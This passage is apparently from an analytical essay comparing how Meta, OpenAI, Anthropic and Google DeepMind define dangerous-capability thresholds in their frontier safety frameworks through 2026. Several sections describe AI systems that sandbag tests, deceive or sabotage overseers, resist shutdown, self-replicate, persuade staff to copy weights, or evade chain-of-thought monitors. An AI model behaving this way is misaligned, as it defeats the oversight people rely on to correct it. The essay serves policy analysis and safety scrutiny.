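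This procedure makes sense if a scenario misses an important obstacle. For example, a group that knows how to make a chemical weapon may still be unable to buy the ingredients. But the procedure also allows Meta to revise its definition of danger after a model has met it, when the company has a strong financial reason to continue. The framework does not require an outside body to approve the change.

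*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* nevertheless praised Meta for combining a clear commitment to stop with a clear process for deciding when to stop, and found no other framework that had both.

The release rules are much stricter for open weights than for a hosted model, because most of Meta's example safeguards need a server. These safeguards include filters against misuse, checks against sanctions lists, and blocks on users in certain countries. Another example, a staged release, gives others time to prepare but does not reduce the model's abilities.

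Meta promised that its tests would account for how it planned to release each model, including the tools that attackers might add. It could therefore decide that a model was safe enough to host even if publishing its weights would be too dangerous. In practice, a high risk rating would make it much harder for Meta to publish a model's weights, and how Meta chooses between a moderate and a high rating affects openness more than its rule on stopping development.

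### How far "uniquely enable" raises the bar

The Center for AI Policy objected that the word "uniquely" was unclear, asking whether a model would still count if another model or a small group of human experts could do the same thing. In version 1.1, Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as one without which the threat scenario would not occur, so Meta's model does not qualify if attackers could get the same result from another model.

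Suppose a new Meta model can help unskilled groups complete the laboratory work in CB 1, which concerns known agents, and that two rival models already available to the public help just as much. In a hypothetical trial, 10% of the groups succeed with only textbooks and the internet, and 40% succeed when they can also use any one of the three models.

Meta's model is not critical risk, because the groups could use a rival model instead. The definition of high risk requires only significant uplift and does not include the word "uniquely". However, Meta says that the control group in an uplift study has existing resources, "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". In the imaginary trial, 40% of the control group therefore succeeds using a rival model. Meta's model does not raise the success rate, so it is moderate risk and Meta can publish the weights. Without AI in the control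 group, the same model would have raised the success rate by 30 percentage points and would probably have been high risk.

Comparison with rivals can therefore lower a model's rating at both the critical level, through the word "uniquely", and the high level, through the choice of control group. The choice of control group affects the release of weights more, because a high rating is enough to block a release.

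The result also depends on how the control group can access rival models. If those models run only on their developers' servers and refuse dangerous requests, they may give the control group little help, and a Meta model without working refusals would show real uplift. If their weights are public too, the control group can remove the refusals. Meta doesn't specify whether the control group uses rival models with their safeguards in place. It also treats uplift studies as optional and leaves the final rating to senior managers, who could still hold back the model in the imaginary trial.

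The usual marginal-risk argument for this kind of comparison is that withholding one more model protects few people if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that once one company lowers its standards, others measure themselves against a lower baseline. It also gives the industry's reply that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage if their competitors continue anyway.

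The argument for comparing a model with its rivals is weaker when the model's weights are open. A rival can stop a hosted model from helping attackers by adding safeguards or withdrawing it. If Meta had published weights because that rival model was available, it could not then withdraw them. Meta later changed both standards in its 2026 revision, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It mostly replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" and judged whether a harm was net new by comparison with a world without general-purpose AI.

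### Criticism and Meta's answers

The cyber outcomes cover only advanced capabilities. Cyber 1 concerns a network with every security update installed and multi-factor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity in more than one way. Many organisations have weaker defences, and a model that cheaply automated attacks on poorly defended hospitals could do enormous damage without achieving this outcome. Cyber 2 is similarly limited to flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find.

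Meta defends its thresholds on the general ground that they should prevent catastrophes without "unduly hindering innovation" in models that do not pose such risks. A model could also be rated high for helping with important parts of a sophisticated attack, even if it could not complete one. But Meta itself lowered the Cyber 1 threshold in 2026 by changing the target to a network with security "typical for that class of environment".

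The Center for AI Policy made the related objection that a model had to have all the enabling capabilities for a scenario before it crossed a threshold, so a model that helped with only one important step would not cross it. This fairly describes the critical level, where the model must enable the whole scenario, but is less accurate for the high level, which requires only significant help with key tasks.

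Meta gives little detail about its testing. It has no fixed set of tests for every model and gives no scores that separate moderate from high risk. Experts discuss the evidence, and senior managers approve the result. Meta names CyberSecEval, a set of cybersecurity tests that it developed and published. It also says that people will try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model once the model reaches "certain levels of performance", which Meta does not define.

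Meta answers that AI evaluation is "a nascent science" and cannot yet provide definitive measures of uplift. That is a good reason not to publish final numbers, but Meta could have published provisional ones. Magic, a small developer of coding models, promised to set up a full system of dangerous-capability tests once a model scored above 50% on a public programming benchmark. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found this figure somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could at least check whether a model had reached it.

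Assessments of Meta's overall approach vary widely. The same study scored Meta's framework at 21%, fourth of the twelve companies and just ahead of Google DeepMind at 20%. It also reports that AI Lab Watch, which rates AI companies on safety, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study attributes the difference to its own focus on written commitments, where Meta does comparatively well, while other ratings also consider safety research and the reports published with each model.

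The most important gap compared with earlier frameworks is the lack of an autonomy category. The Center for AI Policy complained that Meta considered only misuse and ignored the danger from AI agents, which act with little supervision. The complaint about agents is only partly right, because Meta lists autonomous cyber operations and long-term planning among the abilities that its cyber scenarios require. It also considers automated AI research when judging how much an attacker could improve a model, and it recognises that a deceptive model could make test results unreliable.

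In all these cases, though, autonomy matters because it helps a person cause harm or makes testing harder. None of the six outcomes involves a model that copies itself, resists shutdown or pursues a harmful goal that nobody gave it. A model could therefore have reached OpenAI's 2023 Critical level for autonomy, by surviving and copying itself in the outside world, without causing any outcome on Meta's list.

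Meta left room to change the framework's scope. It planned regular workshops with experts to look for new dangers, and wrote that future outcomes might come from "entirely novel risk domains". It could also remove outcomes that no longer met its four tests. The 2026 revision added loss of control.

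## April 2025: OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, ten weeks after Meta's framework came out. It kept cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons as tracked categories. It split the old autonomy category, making AI self-improvement a tracked category and moving the rest to a research list along with nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether, without saying which of its new criteria persuasion had failed to meet.

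### From February to April

OpenAI was already working on the revision when Meta published. OpenAI's update for the Paris summit still listed persuasion. In it, OpenAI said the new version would refine its risk thresholds and safeguards, but did not suggest it might drop a category. OpenAI also mentioned "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers that nobody had yet identified.

In the deep research system card of 25 February, OpenAI rated the tool Medium for persuasion and wrote that it was reconsidering how to assess the risk. This was the first public sign of a rethink. OpenAI also explained that deep research would be a poor choice for propaganda because it was slow, needed a lot of computing power and had usage limits. Anyone planning a mass campaign would probably prefer a cheaper, faster and less wordy model.

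That argument depends partly on how OpenAI sold the tool. Usage caps are a business decision, and OpenAI could have set looser ones for developers using its API. So it was reasonable to ask whether OpenAI kept deep research out of the API because of concerns about persuasion. The company's first statement suggested that it had, but OpenAI later corrected the wording. The persuasion section of the published card does not mention the API.

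The public record doesn't settle whether the first wording or the correction was accurate. If the first wording was, OpenAI limited a product over a Medium rating, though its own rules did not require it to. If the correction was, there is no sign that persuasion ever held back an OpenAI product. After it stopped rating persuasion, OpenAI gave developers API access to deep research versions of o3 and o4-mini (The Decoder, *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*).

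Some people were also suspicious of the timing. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had changed its rules right before releasing o3, and he expected its leaders to rewrite any requirement that got in their way. But the old persuasion rules probably would not have blocked o3. Deep research, which ran on an early version of o3, had scored Medium on persuasion, and the old rules allowed OpenAI to release Medium models.

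### The five tests

Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that passes all five of these tests:

| Test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of ability that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | At least one plausible threat model would leave thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
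| Net new | Without frontier AI, the same people could not cause the outcome at the same scale or cost using existing tools, such as those available in 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it |

OpenAI says in a footnote that Meta's framework informed these criteria "in part". Unlike Meta, OpenAI defined severity with numbers. It says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that it handles many lesser harms elsewhere.

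The wording of the severity test matters for persuasion because the test requires only one plausible threat model. A category can therefore meet it based on its worst case, even if most misuse is minor.

OpenAI still relies heavily on judgement when it applies the tests. It uses what it calls a "holistic risk assessment", which draws on its own research, outside experts, industry bodies and the US government. The chief executive or a delegate decides on both releases and changes to the framework, and the board of directors can reverse those decisions.

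### What moved, and OpenAI's reasons

| Risk on the 2023 list | Status in version 2 | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Meets the five tests |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Meets the five tests |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, and the physical barriers are high |
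| Autonomy: AI self-improvement | Tracked | A distinct and potentially irremediable risk, with its own evaluations |
| Autonomy: long tasks and self-replication | Research categories | The threat models are not yet mature enough |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework | Does not fit the criteria, and many of the problems need society-wide solutions |

OpenAI explained the nuclear change most fully. Basic facts about weapon design are public, but much of the expertise needed to build a working bomb is classified. A builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, which are very hard to get. OpenAI promised to consult US national security officials on how to assess the risk. Mowshowitz disliked most of the cuts but could "live with" this one because he considered biology by far the largest of the four CBRN threats.

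OpenAI split the old autonomy category because it saw three separate abilities in it. Of these, it now tracks only self-improvement, which it fears could accelerate AI capabilities rapidly and in ways that are hard to track. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time between model generations to a fifth of the 2024 figure (for example, to four weeks) and sustains that pace for several months.

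Mowshowitz objected that this last measure would come far too late. Confirming that the threshold had been crossed would take several months, and at four weeks per generation, OpenAI could build three or more new generations of models in that time. He had been told that the measure was only a backstop for the first definition, but he thought that definition also set the bar much too high, since the 2023 framework had rated a model Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, even if it was not superhuman.

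The other two parts of autonomy became research categories. One is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and the other is the ability to survive, replicate and resist shutdown. OpenAI also added sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in tests, and undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that oversee it. For each research category, OpenAI promised to develop threat models, improve its measurements and publish summaries of its findings where feasible.

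Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was wrong to demote self-replication. RepliBench, a new set of tests, had just suggested that models were close to being able to replicate on their own. He also thought it was hopeless to defend only against dangers that a company can describe in detail, especially when the opponent may be a highly capable AI system. For the same reason, he objected that version 2 no longer mentioned unknown unknowns.

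Some of the old autonomy category survives under cybersecurity, where OpenAI warns that a model able to work alone and get past its technical controls could weaken its ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI must therefore have safeguards against misbehavior by any model that is High in cybersecurity before using that model widely inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critical review, welcomed this attention to internal use but criticized the sections on safeguards for not specifying how sure OpenAI has to be that they work.

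*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compared the new list with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a broad catalogue of AI dangers. It found that OpenAI does not prioritize evaluating 21 of the catalogue's 24 categories. This count is a poor measure of how much the framework narrowed in April 2025, because the 2023 list was also short.

### What replaced the persuasion category

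In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI left the risk of persuasion to its Model Spec, usage rules and misuse investigations rather than making it a research category.

OpenAI also argued that society as a whole has to solve many of the problems with AI persuasion. As its own contribution, it cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops a standard for recording where digital content came from. It had also supported state bills on the subject in Florida and California.

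Records of origin can help a viewer recognise a synthetic image or video. They do much less against a chatbot that slowly wins someone's trust, because the person may already know they are talking to an AI. The records are also easy to remove. OpenAI's February update described the C2PA data as a useful signal when "non-adversarial users" leave it in place, but people running a covert campaign would remove it.

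OpenAI said it would keep studying its models' persuasive abilities, including their effects on users' emotional wellbeing. But it no longer promised to measure those abilities before each major release or to publish a rating. It also dropped the Low and Medium levels for every category, saying they had played no part in its decisions. Outsiders therefore lost the only regular public measure of how persuasive OpenAI considered its models.

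### Does persuasion fail the tests?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* praised some of OpenAI's reasons for excluding risks, but asked which criteria persuasion failed and why. OpenAI had written only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Readers have to infer the answer from the wording of the criteria and from what OpenAI and its critics wrote about persuasion elsewhere.

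Persuasion passes the plausibility test on OpenAI's own earlier account. In 2023 the company described several paths to serious harm, including one in which a model talks an employee into copying its weights. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes five scenarios in which AI persuades people to make decisions that weaken the containment, oversight or governance of AI. The paper cites an evaluation in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to convince people on an open-source software project to accept malicious code.

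Measurability was the biggest problem in April 2025. OpenAI had some useful tests, such as the one in which people graded human and AI replies to Reddit posts. It collected 3,000 gradings, and a model above the 95th percentile would have counted as far better than humans. But the measurability criterion requires evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm, and OpenAI had just acknowledged that its evaluations did not capture how real influence campaigns work. *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a Fortune report (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), cites an anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI who similarly said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model is released.

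OpenAI seems to have dropped persuasion on grounds of severity. In its sentence about persuasion, it wrote that the framework covers risks "meeting a specific definition of severe harms", with a footnote to the figures for deaths and economic damage. That definition suits a pandemic or a cyberattack, but it doesn't count political harm. An AI campaign that changed the result of a national election would count as severe only if it also led to mass casualties or enormous economic losses. Damage to democracy had been OpenAI's main example in 2023, so the new definition excluded most of what the category was meant to cover.

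Even so, persuasion could pass the severity test in the worst case. A model at the old Critical level could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. A criminal group with such a model might plausibly steal hundreds of billions of dollars, and Meta already counted widespread economic damage from AI scams as a catastrophic outcome. No model in 2025 was close to that level, but the test covers plausible threats from frontier AI, not only those from current models.

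Persuasion passes the net new test more easily. Governments have long paid staff to run propaganda campaigns, but a small group that could match one at very little cost would count as new, because the test explicitly covers who causes the harm and how much they spend. The 2021 baseline also predates ChatGPT, so OpenAI could not exclude persuasion just because other chatbots were already persuasive.

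Mowshowitz thought that only the last test, whether the harm is instantaneous or irremediable, could technically exclude persuasion. OpenAI, like Meta, could treat the harm as gradual and reversible. He accepted the purpose of the test, because there is less need to prepare in advance for a harm that people can deal with after it begins. But he objected that persuasion can prevent people from dealing with it, since they may no longer want to. In the scenarios of Levy and colleagues, for example, an AI system that persuades the people overseeing it could weaken the controls they would need to correct the problem.

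So persuasion fails at least one test on most readings, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI also left it off the research list. OpenAI created that list partly for abilities that need more threat modelling before anyone can measure them rigorously, which describes persuasion well. Leaving it off makes more sense if OpenAI believed that persuasion could never cause severe harm as the company defined it. OpenAI did not argue for that belief, which would be hard to reconcile with its description of the Critical level 16 months earlier.

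OpenAI also applied its criteria more leniently to self-improvement than to persuasion. It justified tracking self-improvement by calling the risk "potentially irremediable", with severe consequences that are hard to predict. By that standard, a highly persuasive model could also qualify.

### Arguments over the removal

Mowshowitz mainly argued that a company needs to measure a model's persuasive ability well before it becomes dangerous, and he feared that OpenAI would now start too late. He agreed that other teams at OpenAI, and society at large, should deal with moderately persuasive models. But he did not think society could cope with a model that could convince almost anyone of almost anything, even with advance warning. Such a model could presumably also convince its testers that it was not especially persuasive.

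Several critics quoted by Goldman and Kahn were more concerned about current models. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception while language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. OpenAI's severity test has no obvious way to account for this, since it counts total casualties and costs, not how vulnerable the victims are.

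Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks less priority just as their models were getting closer to causing them. Persuasion partly fits that description, because it was the first category to reach Medium in OpenAI's published scores. But OpenAI kept biology on the list, even though it expected its models to reach High there soon. If OpenAI had simply wanted to get rid of inconvenient categories, biology would have been the obvious one to remove.

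The anonymous researcher thought it reasonable for OpenAI to handle malicious persuasion through its terms of service. In this view, a single persuasive essay does little damage. An influence campaign needs fake accounts, an audience and repeated contact, which a company can look for once people are using the model. The company can learn much less about them by testing the model alone before release. OpenAI also already had investigators who could enforce the policy, since they found and shut down influence operations.

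Persuasion is also harder to separate from ordinary use than weapons work is. The same researcher called it more "amorphous and ambivalent" than helping with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Teachers, doctors and charities try to persuade people, and Goldman and Kahn cite research from Cornell and MIT in which talking with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A rule that blocked the release of any highly persuasive model could also block one that explains things unusually well.

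This was a serious practical problem under the 2023 framework, which required safeguards to lower a High score before release. OpenAI's tests had never shown safeguards doing this for persuasion. But version 2 instead asks whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of harm, and OpenAI now calls it "flawed" to rerun ability tests on a model with safeguards. Under the new rule, OpenAI could have kept persuasion as a tracked category and relied on monitoring and account bans as its safeguards. It would only have had to show that these were sufficient before releasing a model rated High.

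The defence is strongest for moderately persuasive models that run on OpenAI's own servers, where the company can see how people use them, and much weaker for open-weight models, which it cannot monitor. The defence also better supports changing how OpenAI assesses persuasion than dropping its promise to assess it before release. Google DeepMind (2025) found a way to include the risk that September, when it added harmful manipulation to its framework, and OpenAI's own 2026 compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, lists it too.

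Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad that OpenAI had updated its framework, but accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. The text of version 2 partly supports this. If the original model was below High, OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a fine-tuned version unless it has reason to suspect a significant increase in ability. OpenAI did not mention this in any of the twelve entries in the framework's change log.

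### When a rival releases a dangerous model

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in a tracked category if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability in that category without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

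OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases changes how strong a model's safeguards must be, but it doesn't remove the need for them or lower the model's rating. In biology, for example, OpenAI still compares a model with the tools available in 2021, however many dangerous models its rivals have released. Meta's framework allows more, because Meta can include existing AI models in the comparison when it decides how dangerous its own model is. Goldman and Kahn described OpenAI's clause too broadly, reporting that the company would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one.

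Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in response to the update that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the clause showed that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions.

Mowshowitz was more sympathetic. He accepted the marginal-risk argument behind the clause and liked that a public announcement would draw attention to the rival's recklessness. But he thought OpenAI could easily misuse the clause, especially if the rival's model was less capable than its own. He wanted OpenAI to name the other company and explain exactly which precautions it was giving up. He also suggested that a trusted third party check that OpenAI's model was no more capable than the rival's and had clearly stronger safeguards.

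His concern about weaker rivals applies especially to open-weight models. If a rival publishes a High model's weights with hardly any safeguards, OpenAI could keep its own safeguards "more protective" with very little effort. The only real limit would then be OpenAI's own judgement that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased, which the clause does not require an outside body to check.

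## 2023 to 2026: how Anthropic and Google DeepMind defined autonomy

By the time OpenAI moved self-replication to its research list in April 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already stopped treating it as a threshold. Both companies had originally set their threshold for autonomy at a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. They came to rely instead on how much a model speeds up AI research, and both added a threshold for models that might work against the people overseeing them.

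Their thresholds changed as follows (a dash means that the version had none of that kind):

| Date | Version | Self-replication | AI research | Deception or sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Replicate and adapt without help | – | – |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | Acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware | Speed up research at a leading laboratory, e.g. triple the pace of algorithmic progress; fully automate AI research at a fraction of the labour cost | – |
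| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Checkpoint only | Significantly advance AI development | – |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | – | Speed up AI progress substantially, e.g. to twice the 2020–2024 rate; fully automate AI research at a competitive cost | Be aware and stealthy enough that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control, first without monitoring and then despite it |
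| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Checkpoint only | Fully automate entry-level AI research; dramatically speed up the growth of AI systems | – |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | – | Have already sped up AI progress substantially; fully automate any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | The same two levels, as illustrations only |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | – | Unchanged | The lower of the two levels, now with required assessments |
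| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | – | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or double the pace of AI progress | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |

### Why Anthropic gave up the self-replication threshold

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set its autonomy threshold at "autonomous replication and adaptation", an ability OpenAI also named in autumn 2023. The policy automatically required stronger safeguards for any model that reached this threshold. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the standard for models that had not reached a dangerous threshold, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against theft and misuse.

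Anthropic's policy set the benchmark for autonomy as "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours". In a public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it replaced the placeholder tasks without updating the policy first, though the original wording arguably required it to. It believed the new tasks were a better test of the same benchmark.

In version 2.0, Anthropic turned self-replication into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but it no longer had to apply those safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, but now believed that the level of self-replication it first had in mind did not justify ASL-3.

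The explanation makes sense for the level Anthropic had been testing, since a model that can do half a day's expert work may still be far from able to earn money, rent servers and evade people who want to shut it down. But this is a reason to raise the threshold, and the changelog records no higher level of self-replication at which safeguards would again be required.

Version 2.0 also introduced a threshold for AI research. Anthropic feared that a model able to significantly advance AI development could make progress unpredictable and too fast for the company to evaluate new risks. It also saw such a model as an early sign that AI might soon automate research in other fields.

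In version 2.1, Anthropic split this threshold in two. The lower level, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. The higher level covered models that could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency.

For a model at AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate dangers from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. Because of this difficulty, it had promised to publish a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant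 that Anthropic's obligation to do this work no longer depended on whether a model crossed the threshold.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. It had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. In version 3.0, it separated the measures it planned to take regardless of what others did from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

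GovAI, an AI governance research institute, argued in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't keep. It thought the overall effect of the changes would depend on how Anthropic carried them out and how other companies reacted.

Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems and one for automated research.

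Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyber attacks, and it probably never did. The changelog goes back to the first version and lists no such threshold being added or dropped. It covers only the most notable changes, but adding or dropping a whole category would surely be among them. METR counted Anthropic among the developers whose frameworks named cyber attacks in 2025, but a policy can name a danger without setting the level of ability that requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set such levels for cyber attacks.

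The misalignment threshold depends on how a model is deployed as well as on its abilities. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals independently and by subterfuge. Such systems must also plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. A model might therefore cross the threshold when Anthropic's own researchers use it widely, but not when it only answers customers' questions. Anthropic expects the danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with evidence about their safety.

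For models at this threshold, Anthropic plans to produce a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the models' abilities and tendencies, Anthropic's monitoring and the overall level of risk. The stricter industry recommendation is that a developer should make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will.

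Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases that argument on eight claims. Two are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it already knows about or that appears only in certain situations. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, which would make their good behaviour in those tests less reassuring.

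Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The conclusion could therefore stop being true as soon as Anthropic builds a more capable model. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not use it, and it removed nothing from the text.

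### Doubling the pace of AI progress

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation leads to a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

For the second case, AI capabilities must improve at least twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. They must also improve at least twice as fast as in the fastest period it has seen without such help, measured over three or more generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

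In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of AI systems grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. If progress were twice as fast, two years' growth would fit into one, and the effective scale would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because twice the research effort may not bring twice the progress.

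Anthropic's definition of the threshold has been hard to settle. Version 3.0 described it as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic ruled out that reading in April 2026. In July it added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI.

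Suppose the pace of progress would have halved because computing power had become scarce, but AI systems doubled it again. The overall pace would stay the same, so Anthropic would not consider the threshold met. It reasons that the pace might then stay steady, while the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic "recursive self-improvement" by AI systems. But the company would depend on its AI systems just as much, and only the misalignment threshold would cover the danger that those systems might sabotage its work.

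Anthropic was soon close to the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that in August the company put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had access to the private version of the risk report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

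According to the news agency AP (2026), METR's wider findings showed that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and saw only the public evidence.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its general pace of progress and the abilities it expected later models to have, not on the performance of its current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one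 is about the direction of the company's research.

Outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This problem will be hard to avoid with any such threshold, since the best evidence that AI is speeding up a company's research may also help its rivals.

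### How Google DeepMind replaced its autonomy level

In version 1.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind treated self-replication mainly as a misuse risk. It feared that someone with harmful aims could direct a model that acquired its own resources, and that a lack of money or computers would do little to limit the damage. The company had drafted several grades of safeguards but had not decided which ones this capability required. If a model neared a threshold before suitable safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing.

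Google DeepMind removed the autonomy level in version 2.0 of its framework. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) names CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and machine learning research as the areas of misuse where early research suggested severe harm was most likely. The version history in later frameworks gives only a date for version 2.0 and does not explain the removal.

Version 2.0 covered part of the old concern in a new section on "deceptive alignment", the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. Google DeepMind took no position on how likely this was. It defined two levels of "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out what steps would serve a goal. At either level, a model could work out and use details of where and how it was running (situational awareness) and get around basic oversight (stealth).

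At the lower level, Google DeepMind proposed that an automated monitor read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model would reach the higher level when monitoring could no longer detect or rule out a serious threat to human control. The company had no safeguard ready for that level and was still researching one.

The company also said that a developer might show such a model was safe to deploy by writing a safety case, an argument with evidence that the risk is low enough. The developer could argue either that the model lacked the ability to undermine human control or that the monitor would catch it if it tried. To support the second argument, testers would run "control evaluations", which check whether deliberate attempts can defeat the monitoring.

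Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) was stricter than Version 2.0 about research automation but looser about deception. Google DeepMind had previously treated research automation only as a form of misuse. Version 3.0 added the concern that models with this ability might also be better at undermining human control, and that companies would have a strong incentive to use them more widely. It therefore required a safety case before the company used such a model internally on a large scale, whereas Version 2.0 had required one only before general release.

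The two deception levels, however, became "illustrative only", and Google DeepMind set no conditions for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Version 2.0 had called automated monitoring an effective safeguard, but version 3.0 called it "one possible mitigation".

Google DeepMind also changed its threshold for accelerating AI research. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, and gave a doubling as an example. Version 3.0 removed "can" and the example. A model with the necessary ability now reaches the threshold only after it has sped up progress, and outsiders have no figure to compare that progress with. Google DeepMind also sets earlier alert thresholds to warn it that a model may soon reach a capability threshold. Anthropic is easier to hold to its definition, which includes a number and covers acceleration that the company only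 expects.

### The level for stealth and situational awareness

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published on 17 April 2026, merged misalignment with machine learning research. It also introduced "tracked capability levels", which mark risks of significant but not severe harm. Unlike OpenAI's similarly named tracked categories, these are levels of ability within a risk area. One of them covers stealth and situational awareness, in almost the same words as the lower deception level in versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 3.1 has no higher deception level.

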